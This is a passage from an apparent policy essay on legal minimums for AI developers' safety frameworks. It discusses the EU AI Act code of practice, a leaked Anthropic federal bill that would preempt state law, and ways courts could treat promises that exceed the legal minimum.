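Setting minimum content by law partly avoids this problem, because a developer cannot soften a rule that someone else wrote. The European Union has partly done this. Developers of the riskiest general-purpose models can show that they comply with its AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give regulators a framework that meets specified criteria. Developers still have an incentive to soften whatever they add beyond the minimum. Federal legislation could also lower a minimum that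 US states had set. Anthropic drafted a federal bill that leaked in October 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

The most promising combination is a legal minimum that plaintiffs can use in court, with some protection for promises that go further. A judge could exclude those promises from evidence or, as Indiana's courts do with company manuals, tell jurors that a company may choose to do more than the law requires. Promising more would then be less risky for developers, and falling below the minimum would still count against them. The difficulty is keeping the minimum current, given that Anthropic revised its own policy eight times in less than three years.
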